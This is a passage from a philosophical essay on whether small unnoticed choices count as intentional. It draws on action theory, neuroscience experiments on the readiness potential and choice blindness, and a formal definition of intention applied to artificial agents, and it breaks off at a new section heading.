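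Many people have to choose between a career and a family, or between kindness and honesty. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that such conflicts between values are cases of indeterminacy, like the Cabinet, and applies the same theory to them.

### Controlling a decision before one knows what it will be

If people sometimes select at random, or do not know what they will decide until they decide it, it is unclear how they control their decisions. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, illustrates the problem with a 1987 basketball game. When Magic Johnson drove towards the basket to take a hook shot, he intended to take that shot and could adjust his movements accordingly. Four seconds earlier, he had been deciding whether to shoot from where he stood. At that moment he intended only to decide what to do, and that intention could not guide him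 towards waiting any more than towards shooting.

Hugh McCann answers that a person who decides intends to decide exactly as she does. Shepherd objects that if nothing beforehand explains this intention, it is a mystery how she controls it. Wanting to do whatever is best is not enough either, because she still has to find out what that is. Some philosophers conclude that decisions are not actions at all. Galen Strawson thinks most decisions happen to a person, like reflexes, when she has finished thinking.

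Shepherd compares deciding to skilled movement. A woman dancing to a band intends to dance, and she swivels her hips. She did not plan the swivel, but it is intentional because she knows how to make such movements and fits them to the music as she hears it. Similarly, a skilled deliberator knows how to imagine, compare and question her options, and how to stop by forming an intention. She stops when she notices a sign that it is time to, such as a good enough reason or a lack of time. Her decision gets its content from the plan she is attending to at that point, and she did not need to know that content in advance.

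This explains how a person controls when she stops deliberating, and how her decision can reflect the reasons she has noticed. It explains less when she is picking between equal options. Shepherd suggests that she may be uncertain for a moment, see that it does not matter which option she takes, attend to one and decide on it. She controls the decision to stop deliberating and take something, but if chance drew her attention to that option, she did not control which one she took. This does not matter with tins of soup, because she had no preference between them.

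Shepherd also accepts that a person who was never uncertain has not decided anything. Such a person acquires an intention without the mental act of forming one. A shopper who pauses over the tins, even briefly, may decide to take the one on the left. If she reaches for it without pausing, she intends to take it but has not decided to.

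## Whether small choices made unawares are intended

The woman who wrote to her landlord about a crack did not pause between "large" and "big", so on Shepherd's account she did not decide on either word. She also did not notice which word she was using, whereas the shopper can see which tin she is reaching for. Suppose the woman is a fluent typist and typed the letter. She pressed the space bar after each word without noticing which thumb she used.

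### "I was not aware I was doing that"

Anscombe allowed that idle actions can be intentional, because her question "Why?" still applies when the person answers "for no particular reason", as the shopper could about her tin. The question does not apply to something the person was unaware of doing. If the landlord asks the typist why she wrote "large" rather than "big", she may well reply, "Did I?" In that case she did not write "large" intentionally, although she was intentionally telling him about the crack.

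Her reply an hour later may only show that she has forgotten. If she could have told a friend who interrupted her mid-word what she was writing, then she knew it at the time, even if she wasn't consciously thinking about it. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis, in *Essentially Intentional Action*, point out that a ballerina can intentionally dance gracefully without thinking about whether she is graceful. But they hold that a person must have some idea of what she is doing. They take the oddness of "I had no idea I was trying to poison the water" as a sign that people cannot try, in the ordinary sense, without doing so intentionally. By contrast, "I had no idea I had written 'large'" sounds quite normal.

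Suppose the typist would have had to look at the screen to find out which word she had used. Piñeros Glasscock's *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Sarah Paul. A driver signals a left turn out of habit without realising it, and could find out only by looking at the dashboard. Paul suggests that she signals intentionally without knowing it. A defender of Anscombe can reply that the driver knows unconsciously, but this is hard to believe if she has to look. Once the driver learns that she signalled, she can explain why, because she was about to turn left. But the typist can explain only why she used some word for the size of the crack, not why she used "large" rather than "big". Someone could therefore agree with Paul about the driver and still deny that the typist chose "large" intentionally.

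Some movements do not seem to be intentional under any description. In *The Will* (1980), Brian O'Shaughnessy called them *sub-intentional*. His best-known example is the idle movement of the tongue, which a person makes without awareness and for no reason. He still counted it as something she does, unlike the beating of her heart. Such movements are a problem for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception of action. On one version of it, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Alerting a burglar by turning on a light meets this condition because the person turned on the light intentionally, but idly moving the tongue does not.

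The typist's thumb is a different case, because pressing the space bar was part of typing a letter, which she was doing intentionally. (If she was also jiggling her foot, that was probably sub-intentional.) Her thumb movement also had a purpose, but a person can have a purpose without acting intentionally. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis imagine a sleepwalker, David, who pulls at the handle of his sister's locked door in order to open it. He does not do this intentionally, since he is asleep. The typist was awake and knew that she was typing. On Anscombe's view, the word and the thumb movement belong to her as parts of that larger action, but she would have had to be aware of them to choose them intentionally.

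### Details that an intention covers

Bratman's basketball player intends only to take the jump shot and relies on skill for his footwork. Similarly, the typist intends to tell her landlord about the crack and relies on her fluency to choose the words and move her thumbs. Bratman's view therefore allows that she may have written "large" intentionally without having intended to write it.

It is less clear that a person can do something intentionally, without intending it, when she does not notice that she is doing it. The player notices how he is using his injured foot, and the marathon runner thinks about her sneakers. Bratman also discussed someone who catches a ball that a friend throws without warning. He knows that he is catching a ball and seems to do so intentionally, though he need not have formed an intention to. Setiya's rule is that when a person does something intentionally without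 directly intending it, she foresees or desires it as a consequence of something she does intend. The typist did not foresee that she would write "large", and she had no particular desire to.

Her plan does distinguish her choice of word from a slip. Typing "tiny" would not have carried out her intention, whereas typing "large" did. But "big" would have worked equally well, so her plan explains why she used a word with that meaning, and something else must explain why she used "large" rather than "big". *Choice At Different Abstraction Levels*, a short speculative essay from Overcoming Bias, suggests that noise and habit contribute a good deal to choices this small, while conscious goals better explain middle-sized choices, such as driving to a shop because it is too hot to walk.

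If the word is hers because her plan covers it, it matters what she left open. Suppose she has forgotten that her lease requires tenants to pay for a survey of any crack they report as "large". She used whichever adjective came to mind because she thought nothing depended on the choice. Her plan covered describing the crack as large, but not agreeing to pay for a survey.

### Being ready to correct

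Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening, not because of how it was caused. In his example, a driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to step in. Frankfurt distinguished guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism inside her, such as the one that adjusts the size of her pupils when the light fades. The idea also applies to simple animals. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them with strings.

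The typist did not notice choosing "large", but she corrects slips such as "lagre" and deletes words that say the wrong thing, so she would have deleted "tiny". On Frankfurt's account, "large" is her own doing because she would have stepped in if it had been a mistake. That does not make it intentional in the ordinary sense. Frankfurt reserved "intentional action" for what a person undertakes more or less deliberately, and held that people also perform actions that are not intentional in this sense.

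She must also be able to correct what goes wrong. A driver whose steering has failed is not guiding the car, however ready he feels to correct its course. If the typist is copying a surname that she has misread, she cannot correct the spelling. And because neither "large" nor "big" was a mistake, her readiness to correct mistakes did not favour either word, just as a driver can keep his car in its lane without choosing an exact line through it.

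Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, doubt that a person can control an action without knowing what she is doing. To adjust her course, she has to monitor her action successfully, and they find it natural to say that such monitoring is knowing what she is doing. They argue that justified true belief is not enough. In their example, the goddess Artemis shoots at a papier-mâché statue that looks like a deer, and her arrow passes through it and hits a real deer behind it. Her belief that she is shooting a deer is justified and true, but it is true only by luck, so she does not shoot the deer intentionally.

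Beddor and Pavese allow this knowledge to be implicit, like a skilled athlete's awareness of her movements. But a person can detect mistakes without knowing which of several correct things she has done. The typist may notice only that nothing has gone wrong, which would also be true if she had written "big". Beddor and Pavese could accept this and say that she controls whether the sentence is right but not whether it contains "large".

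### Intending at a lower level

In a 2008 paper, Elisabeth Pacherie divided intentions into three levels. At lunchtime the typist forms a *distal* intention to write to her landlord that evening. When she sits down, a *proximal* intention fits this plan to the situation, so she starts typing at this keyboard now and keeps going. *Motor* intentions then specify the force, direction and timing of each finger movement and adjust them within fractions of a second. People are mostly unaware of their motor intentions. On this account, the typist did intend to press the space bar with her left thumb, but only at the motor level.

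The word "large" is harder to place in Pacherie's scheme. Choosing it involved more than movement, since she could have spoken it or written it by hand, but she did not consciously choose it at the proximal level. The scheme seems to require either a further level for wording or proximal intentions with some unconscious details.

Motor intentions also serve few of the functions that intentions have in Bratman's theory. The typist cannot build other plans around her left thumb, and she has no opportunity to reconsider using it. Someone might object that "motor intention" is just a name for the mechanisms that carry out real intentions. Pacherie can answer that each level guides and monitors what happens below it, but she would then be claiming that guidance makes a state an intention, which Bratman denies.

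Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia raised a further difficulty in 2014, which they called the interface problem. An intention to type the word "crack" has content like that of a sentence, so a person can reason with it. A representation of finger movements has a different format, closer to a map than to a sentence. For the typist to do what she intends, the intention and the representation have to match, and not by luck. But she cannot deduce a pattern of forces and positions from a sentence, just as nobody can find a written address on an unlabeled map unless something connects the two.

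Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggested that an intention can point to a movement, as the words "do it like that" do, and leave the motor representation to supply the details. Pacherie and Myrto Mylopoulos proposed that practice links the idea of an action to a stored routine. When the typist means to type "crack", the routine for typing it becomes active, and information from her fingers and eyes fills in the rest. Either proposal would explain how a plan can cover movements that she never thinks about. Either would also explain why a muscle twitch that happened to press the space bar at the right moment would not be her action, since the twitch would not have come from her intention to type.

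### Endorsing the word afterwards

Before posting the letter, the woman might read it through, see "large" and leave it in. In an earlier paper (1971), Frankfurt argued that people can identify with some of their desires by wanting to have them and to be moved by them. He was writing about motives, but a person can take a similar attitude to a word. Once the woman has approved the word, she intends the letter to say "large".

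Her later endorsement of "large" does not show that she intended to write it when she typed it. If a spelling checker had replaced "big" with "large" and she had approved the change, she would have adopted a word that she never typed. Endorsement can make the wording of the letter hers, but it cannot make her the one who originally selected it.

The typist also cannot undo a selection by rejecting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, Velleman argued that if a person disowns the motives that cause her action, their causing it does not amount to her taking part in it. Alfred Mele replied that she does take part, though in a defective way. Mele's reply fits the typist, because even if she rereads the letter and wishes she had written "big", she still wrote "large" through her own fluency.

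### Deciding without knowing it

When the woman rereads her letter, she decides to keep the word. Sarah Paul's account of how people know what they intend suggests that she could not have decided on it earlier without knowing. Paul distinguishes a decision, a conscious event, from an intention, a lasting state that shapes later thought and action. A person knows her decision as she makes it, because taking a question to be settled is part of what settles it. Deciding to do something normally produces an intention to do it, so she can conclude, without observing her own behaviour, that she intends what she has decided to do.

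Paul developed this account in response to Richard Moran, who held that a person can find out what she intends by considering what she has reason to do. Paul objects that reasons often do not single out one option. A runner at a fork may take the right-hand path and know that she intends to, although she had no reason to prefer it. People also knowingly intend things they think they ought not to do. A drunk can know that he intends to go on a bender even though all his reflection counts against it.

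On this account, a person can still intend something without knowing it. Paul describes Anna, who decides to end a love affair. Her desire to continue it is so strong that she never comes to intend to end it, and she unknowingly intends to carry on. Paul also allows that people sometimes settle on something unconsciously, though she keeps the word "decision" for conscious cases. The typist may have settled on "large" in that way. The typist consciously decided to report the crack, and knew that decision only under the description she had in mind.

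Paul's account also helps explain what rereading can do. She imagines finding that she has a plan to build a squirrel house. She can see reasons for and against it but cannot remember deciding to build it, so the plan begins to seem alien to her. She can settle the matter by deciding again, which tells her what she intends from now on but not what she intended before. In the same way, the typist who keeps "large" learns what she now wants the letter to say, but not why she typed the word.

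### A series of tiny changes

Anscombe's judgment about the unnoticed word depends on the claim that people know what they are doing when they act intentionally. Piñeros Glasscock argues that this is false even for someone paying full attention. He adapts an argument Timothy Williamson published in 2000. Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if anyone in it is in a position to know that she is, and argues that no interesting condition is luminous.

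In Piñeros Glasscock's example, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water. The water is clean at noon and slowly gets dirtier, until by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus is a skilled mopper and concentrates throughout. At noon he is intentionally cleaning the floors and knows it, and at midnight he knows that he is making them dirtier. The argument divides the time between into milliseconds:

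1. Assume that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it intentionally.
2. Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at noon, so he knows that he is.
3. He cannot tell the situation in one millisecond from the situation in the next. If he knows that he is intentionally cleaning at one moment, he must still be doing so a millisecond later, or his belief would have been too close to false to count as knowledge.
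4. So he is intentionally cleaning a millisecond after noon and, by the assumption, he knows it.
5. Repeating this reasoning about 43 million times leads to the conclusion that he is intentionally cleaning at midnight, which he is not.

Piñeros Glasscock gives up the assumption in step 1. Step 3 relies on the principle that knowledge needs a margin for error, which he supports with the case of a man in a field full of fake barns who happens to point at the only real one and says, "That's a barn." The man is right, but he could so easily have been wrong that he does not seem to know that it is a barn. Some philosophers reject the principle, so they need not accept the argument.

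A defender of Anscombe might say that Sisyphus is not relying on luck, because his intention makes it true that he is cleaning. Piñeros Glasscock answers with Anscombe's own example of a director who puts up a building by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. Suppose the electrician carries out every order perfectly, but all the other workers ignore or bungle theirs. The director is right about the wiring, but he would have been wrong about anything else he ordered that day, so he does not seem to know that the electrician is wiring the building. Similarly, Sisyphus controls his mop but not whether the water is clean.

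Another doubt, from a comment on the Blog of the APA (2018), is that arguments of this kind assume that finding out whether something is so does not affect whether it is so. That may be false of a person's own actions, since a typist who starts to watch her thumbs may begin to use them differently. Piñeros Glasscock tries to avoid this by having Sisyphus attend to his work all day, so that he can find out without having to start paying attention.

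The argument also applies to trying. In another of Piñeros Glasscock's cases, a patient who has just worked a double shift lies in bed and keeps moving her finger for as long as she can. As she falls asleep, her commitment to moving it fades gradually, and at some point she is still trying without knowing it. If so, a typist who nods off over her letter is also, for a moment, trying to type without knowing it.

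Beddor and Pavese agree that the assumption in step 1 is false, but think a weaker one survives. It requires a person who is doing something intentionally to know that she is *doing* it, but not that she is doing it *intentionally*. If Sisyphus knows at noon that he is cleaning, then he is still cleaning a millisecond later, but it does not follow that he is still doing so intentionally. The weaker assumption therefore does not imply that he still knows he is cleaning, and the argument cannot continue to the next millisecond. On this view, there is a last millisecond at which he cleans intentionally. In the next he is still cleaning, but no longer intentionally, because he no longer knows that he is cleaning. It is odd that the change should happen there, though any sharp boundary in such a gradual series would seem odd.

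Their reply fails if there is anything people can do only intentionally. Anscombe thought greeting someone was an example. Beddor and Pavese imagine Diogenes greeting souls who arrive in the Underworld one minute apart, heartily at nine in the morning and not at all by midnight. If he can greet people only intentionally, then whenever he greets someone he knows that he is greeting them, and because knowledge requires a margin for error, he must also greet the next arrival. Repeating this step 900 times implies that he greets the soul who arrives at midnight, which contradicts the assumption that he ignores that soul.

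They therefore deny that greeting is always intentional. In their example, a taxi driver falsely tells Glen that the local custom is to greet people by waving the left hand. Glen means to wave his left hand but confuses it with his right, so he happens to give the correct greeting. He greets his acquaintance, but only by luck, and so not intentionally.

Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis instead hold that some things, such as lying, can only be done intentionally, and they give up the claim that intentional action requires knowledge. They describe someone who goes out on a dark night to refill the house's water supply with a pump. The pump works, and the landlord has said so, but the landlord often lies. In their view, this person is intentionally replenishing the water without knowing it. Beddor and Pavese would have to say that this action, like Artemis's, is not intentional. But Artemis was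 aiming at a statue, whereas the person at the pump is using the right means in the right way and lacks only good evidence that it works. That makes the pump a better example of intentional action without knowledge.

If the typist had no idea which word she was writing, both sides would conclude that she wrote the letter intentionally but did not intentionally write "large". Beddor and Pavese require her to know, at least implicitly, that she was writing "large". Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis require only that she had some idea that she was, as the person at the pump has some idea that the water is flowing. She meets neither requirement if she could have found out only by reading the screen.

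## Experiments on people who choose without noticing

Philosophers can stipulate what the typist and the driver who signals out of habit were aware of, because both are imaginary. Experimenters have to ask real people what they were aware of, then compare the answers with a record of what their brains or hands were doing.

### The urge to move

Electrodes on the scalp pick up a slow change in voltage, called the *readiness potential*, that begins up to a second or more before a person moves voluntarily. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether people are already aware of wanting to move when this change begins.

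Each participant watched a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. After the first circuit, she flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever the urge came, without planning the movement. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. The results come from five college students who each attended at least six sessions. The experimenters averaged 40 movements at a time because they could not measure the readiness potential reliably in a single trial.

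On average, participants reported the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. The readiness potential usually began about 350 milliseconds before the urge in series where participants said they had planned none of the movements, and it began about 800 milliseconds before the urge in series where they remembered planning some. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it.

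These times depend on how well people can match a feeling to a position on a dial. To check this, the experimenters gave weak pulses to the hand at unpredictable moments, and participants on average reported feeling them about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this error puts the urge at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap. Participants also placed their movements about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. Errors of this size are too small to close the gap, but nobody could check the reported urges directly. Libet and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out that participants had become aware earlier and forgotten it.

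It is also doubtful that the participants were timing an intention. They mostly described the experience as "wanting" or an "urge", and Alfred Mele has argued that an urge to act is not yet an intention to act. The participants' reports support him, because they sometimes felt an urge, held back and waited for another, so feeling an urge had not settled what they would do.

The participants had already formed a conscious intention to flex a hand at some point in each trial. They had left open only the exact moment, so the experiment concerns a micro-choice. Three of the five said a few of their movements surprised them because they had felt no urge beforehand, but even then they were doing what they had agreed to do.

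Libet and colleagues suggested that the time between the urge and the movement was long enough for a conscious veto. To study the origins of such vetoes, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won’t*, let people choose between pressing a key quickly and briefly holding back. They concluded from measurements of 13 participants that brain activity just before the signal to choose predicted decisions to hold back. If so, a veto can also begin without the person noticing.

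### Left or right

Libet's participants chose when to move but not what to do. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues gave people two buttons, one under each index finger. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they chose a button and pressed it at once, then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. The team scanned 14 people and analysed the results of 12, excluding one who had pressed the right-hand button too often and another who had often reported deciding well before pressing.

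The team trained a pattern-recognition program on nine runs of the experiment to distinguish the brain activity that came before left and right presses, then tested it on the tenth. The program predicted the choice better than chance from activity in a region at the very front of the brain seven seconds before the decision. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which responds to nerve activity with a delay, so the team estimated that the nerve activity came up to ten seconds before the decision. In about nine out of ten trials, participants said they had decided within the second before pressing. A small error in reporting the time of the decision could not explain a lead this long.

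The predictions were not very accurate, however. In a doctoral thesis on this experiment and two later ones, Soon (2017), in *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, gives the accuracy as about 60 percent, where guessing would score 50. Information theory offers another way to measure this. Learning which of two equally likely buttons someone will press takes one bit of information. If the program is right 60 percent of the time for both buttons, its prediction supplies

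1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

or about 3 percent of what an observer would need to be certain.

An accuracy of 60 percent could have arisen in several ways. Perhaps each choice began with a slight leaning, which became the final choice six times in ten. Perhaps the brain had fully settled one choice in five and left the rest open, which would also give 60 percent, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Or the brain may have settled every choice and the scanner measured the result poorly, since it divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across, each containing a great many nerve cells. Only in the first case would 0.6 measure how far each choice had been settled.

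The program might also have been detecting traces of the previous choice, if participants tended to alternate or repeat themselves. The team argued against this, noting that the sequences of presses looked random and that the signal appeared about 12 seconds after the previous trial ended. From a pool of 36 volunteers, they had also chosen participants who used both buttons about equally often without being told to.

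In 2011, Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and again found predictive activity at the front of the brain (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*). According to Soon's thesis, the patterns there became more stable as the conscious decision approached. In a third experiment, participants chose between adding and subtracting numbers, and early brain activity again predicted their choices with about 60 percent accuracy. This suggests that the early activity is not only preparation for moving a particular hand. The three experiments came from overlapping teams, so they are not fully independent.

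John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on all three, said in a press release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that it was not yet known where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a choice that these regions have prepared. On Bratman's theory, an intention has to settle the matter, so a leaning that the person could still reverse might influence her choice without being an intention.

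### Random activity that crosses a threshold

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential. Activity in the brain rises and falls at random all the time. If a person has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, she may move when this activity happens to cross a threshold. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, describe the model and extend it. The level of activity, x, changes over each short interval Δt as follows:

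change in x = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a constant push towards acting that comes from the demands of the task, and k is a leak that pulls x back harder the higher x gets. Suppose I is 0.1 and k is 0.5. Without noise, x would rise until the push and the leak balanced, at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the person will move only when noise carries x the rest of the way.

According to the model, the gradual build-up results from how researchers calculate the readiness potential. They line up their recordings by the moment of movement and average backwards, which leaves out the times when activity rose and no movement followed. Similarly, someone could find the first day above 30 degrees in each summer on record and average the temperatures over the weeks before. The graph would climb gradually, because hot days tend to follow warm ones. It would not show that a hot day was already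 on its way when the line began to rise, because it leaves out the warm spells that no hot day followed.

Libet and colleagues considered a model of this kind in 1983 but argued that something must still bias the random process when the readiness potential begins, so an unconscious event would still come first. In Schurger's model, nothing special needs to happen at that moment. The push toward movement is present throughout, and the apparent starting point comes from averaging across trials.

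The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a second experiment, in which Schurger's team tested a new prediction of the model. Participants pressed a button whenever they liked, but sometimes had to press it immediately when they heard a sound, which came at unpredictable times. According to the model, they should respond quickly if activity happened to be near the threshold when the sound came. The fastest responses should therefore follow a slow build-up that began before the sound, even though nobody could have been preparing for it. The recordings showed such a build-up.

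According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, this account places the decision to move about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is also about when Libet's participants felt the urge to move, by his corrected timing. If the model is right, they may have become aware of wanting to move at about the time their brains made the decision, rather than well after it.

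*Probing for intentions* describes the readiness potential's role in starting actions as contested, and notes that the activity of single nerve cells in two brain regions also ramps up or down before voluntary movements. Early versions of Schurger's model used noise in which each moment was independent of the last. Schurger (2018) revised the model in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, using noise correlated over time, as noise in the brain is known to be.

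If the model is right, the participant's position resembles that of the woman who tossed a coin to decide which friend to phone. The participant intends to move at some point, and random noise in her brain determines when. But unlike the woman, who chose to use a coin and would have said so, the participant neither chose to leave the timing to chance nor knew that chance determined it. It seemed to her that she simply picked a moment.

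### Choices with consequences

A person has no reason to flex her wrist now rather than a second later, so Maoz and colleagues tested whether the readiness potential also appears when people choose for reasons. Their participants first rated 50 non-profit organisations, many of them on opposite sides of disputes such as gun control and abortion. They then saw the organisations in pairs and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In *deliberate* trials, they chose which organisation might receive $1,000. In *arbitrary* trials, both might receive $500, whichever key they pressed. A lottery decided which choices would count towards real donations.

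The 18 participants included in the analysis took about 2.3 seconds to make deliberate choices and 1.0 second to make arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings 91 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for arbitrary choices, which is close to chance.

A clear readiness potential came before arbitrary choices, but the average signal before deliberate choices did not differ significantly from zero. The build-up over the last second was significant in 14 of the 18 people for arbitrary choices and in five for deliberate ones. Longer thinking time does not seem to explain the difference. The signals still differed when the team compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, where the average times were only 0.23 seconds apart.

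Failing to detect a signal does not prove that it is absent. The team's first test of whether the data favoured absence was inconclusive, but a second test, which measured the signal against a different baseline, gave moderate support. The authors think absence is the best interpretation, but accept that the readiness potential might be present and much weaker before deliberate choices. The readiness potential cannot simply reflect preparation to move, because the movements were the same in both kinds of trial. A later signal, linked to preparing to move a particular hand, did not differ between the two kinds of trial.

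Maoz and colleagues explain the result by adding a second process to Schurger's model, one that weighs the values of the options. In deliberate trials, this process triggers the movement, while the random process drifts without determining the choice. The extended model reproduces the pattern in the recordings, but Maoz and colleagues built it on the assumption that different processes determine the choice in the two kinds of trial, and they do not claim that it is the only model that would fit.

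Their experiment provides little evidence about when people became aware of deciding. They did not use Libet's clock, because earlier research suggested that people may infer when they decided partly from when they moved, and that watching a clock changes the readiness potential. They therefore do not claim to have shown that consciousness plays a larger part in deliberate choices. But their results make it risky to apply Libet's findings to a choice made for reasons. The typist had reasons for reporting the crack, even if her choice of "large" over "big" was more like an arbitrary key press.

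### Corrections that people do not notice

In 1998 Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod reported an experiment on people's unawareness of how they move their hands. Participants drew a line straight ahead on a tablet with a stylus. They could not see their hand, only a line on a screen that seemed to show where the stylus was going. In some trials a computer tilted this line to the left or right by up to 10 degrees, so participants had to steer their hand the opposite way to make the line on the screen look straight.

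They did so successfully, but when asked which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed and tended to say it had moved more or less straight ahead. A hand that travels 20 centimetres at an angle of 10 degrees ends up about 3.5 centimetres to one side.

The participants knew they were drawing a straight line, and did so intentionally. They did not know they were also steering to one side, so on Anscombe's view they were not doing so intentionally under that description. But the sideways movement was not an accident, because they adjusted it to what they saw and it served their purpose. It fits Frankfurt's idea of an action that a person guides without undertaking it deliberately, and Pacherie's idea of a motor intention.

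The result counts somewhat against Beddor and Pavese's view that controlling an action requires knowing what one is doing. They could reply that the participants controlled the line on the screen, which they could see, or that they knew implicitly how their hands were moving. The second reply is harder to defend, because the participants gave a wrong answer when asked, whereas a skilled athlete may just be unable to describe her movements. However, the participants were asked after each movement had ended, so they may have had some sense of the correction as they made it and then trusted the straight line they remembered seeing.

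### Reasons for a choice they did not make

The typist might give the landlord a reason for writing "large" even if she had none at the time. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test how readily people do this. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then slid that photograph across the table and sometimes asked her to explain her choice. In some trials he used a hidden duplicate to give her the photograph she had not chosen.

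Each of the 120 participants chose between two faces in each of 15 pairs of photographs, and the experimenters switched the photographs in three of the pairs. Participants spotted only about 13 percent of the switches at the time. The figure was no more than about a quarter even when it included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many people explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which could not have been the reason for the original choice.

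Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with the ones people gave for photographs they really had chosen. The two sets were similarly emotional, detailed and confident. People may also make up many of their reasons for real choices. Or their real reasons may often have been vague enough to fit both faces, such as a liking for friendly smiles. This second possibility can't account for cases like the earrings, where the reason fit only one face, but it could account for others.

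The switch came after the participants had chosen, so it cannot show that they chose unintentionally. They had looked at both faces and pointed to the one they preferred. A few seconds later, many of them did not remember the face well enough to notice the exchange, and had no reason to check for one, since people do not normally expect an experimenter to swap the cards. They were in much the same position as the letter-writer who approves a word her spelling checker put in. Their explanations may express a real liking for the face in front of them, but not their reason for pointing at the other one.

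The experiment also affects how much weight to give answers to Anscombe's question "Why?" when it is asked after the event. A fluent answer is normally good evidence that the agent had a reason, but Johansson's participants gave fluent answers about choices they had never made. If the typist tells her landlord that she wrote "large" because it sounded more formal, she may be remembering a reason or inventing one, and she may not be able to tell which, so "Did I?" could be a more accurate answer, though a less satisfying one.

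## Whether artificial agents have intentions

Experimenters can ask people what they meant to do, even if some of the answers are made up. A language model will also produce an answer, but researchers disagree about whether it has any intentions to report. Some define intention by how an agent behaves, so even a program that cannot speak may have intentions. Others look inside the model for states that function as intentions. A third group denies that a language model is the kind of thing that can commit to anything, and thinks that selecting its words partly at random does not change this.

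### Intention read from behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it also guaranteed that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants. If they were going to grow anyway, leaving them alone would suit her just as well, so she intends to make them grow.

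The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were getting the money anyway, but he would still want to light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

When chance affects what happens, Ward and colleagues apply the definition to one *setting* at a time, where a setting fixes every chance factor. They compare policies, which are rules for what to do given what the agent observes. In the simplest case, with a single outcome O, an agent that follows policy π intentionally causes O in a setting if that setting belongs to a set w, and there is another policy π̂ it could have followed, such that

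E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed in w]

Here U is how well things go for the agent and E is the expected value. Fixing O in w means that, in the settings in w, O turns out as it would have under π, whatever the agent does. No smaller set within w may satisfy the inequality. If an agent acts for several outcomes at once, no smaller set of those outcomes may satisfy it either.

Suppose a clinic's program decides whether to text a patient a reminder about her appointment. Her attendance is worth 10, and sending the text subtracts 1. There is a 0.5 chance that she will come anyway, a 0.3 chance that she will come only if reminded, and a 0.2 chance that she won't come either way.

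| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Text her | 10 × 0.8 − 1 = 7 |
| Don't text her | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Don't text her, but fix her attendance where she needs a reminder | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |

Because 8 is more than 7, the program intentionally causes her to attend in the setting where she needs a reminder. It does not do so in the setting where she would have come anyway, as fixing her attendance there changes nothing.

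The text makes a difference only three times in ten, so this definition does not include the belief condition. Ward and colleagues left it out deliberately. They draw on Hal Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent that could apply to algorithms, one of which is that an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely. By their definition, Davidson's carbon copier intends to make ten copies when he presses hard.

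The rule against unnecessary settings has an odd consequence, however. Suppose the 0.3 chance consists of a 0.25 chance that the patient has forgotten the appointment and a 0.05 chance that she thinks the clinic has cancelled it. If we fix her attendance only in the case where she has forgotten, the value of not texting rises to 7.5, which is enough. The program therefore does not intentionally cause her to attend when she thinks the clinic has cancelled, even though the text would make her attend in either case.

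Ward and colleagues built on a 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. As Ward and colleagues describe it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no other outcome would be better for it. They object with the example of a program that recommends videos and gains whenever a user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program, though nothing it recommends can bring this about. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the "watching" that happens while the user sleeps, but not the watching it secures with addictive videos, because that is only second best. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the program intends the watching it secures with addictive videos, but not the "watching" that happens during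 sleep. They prove that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

### Testing the definition on real systems

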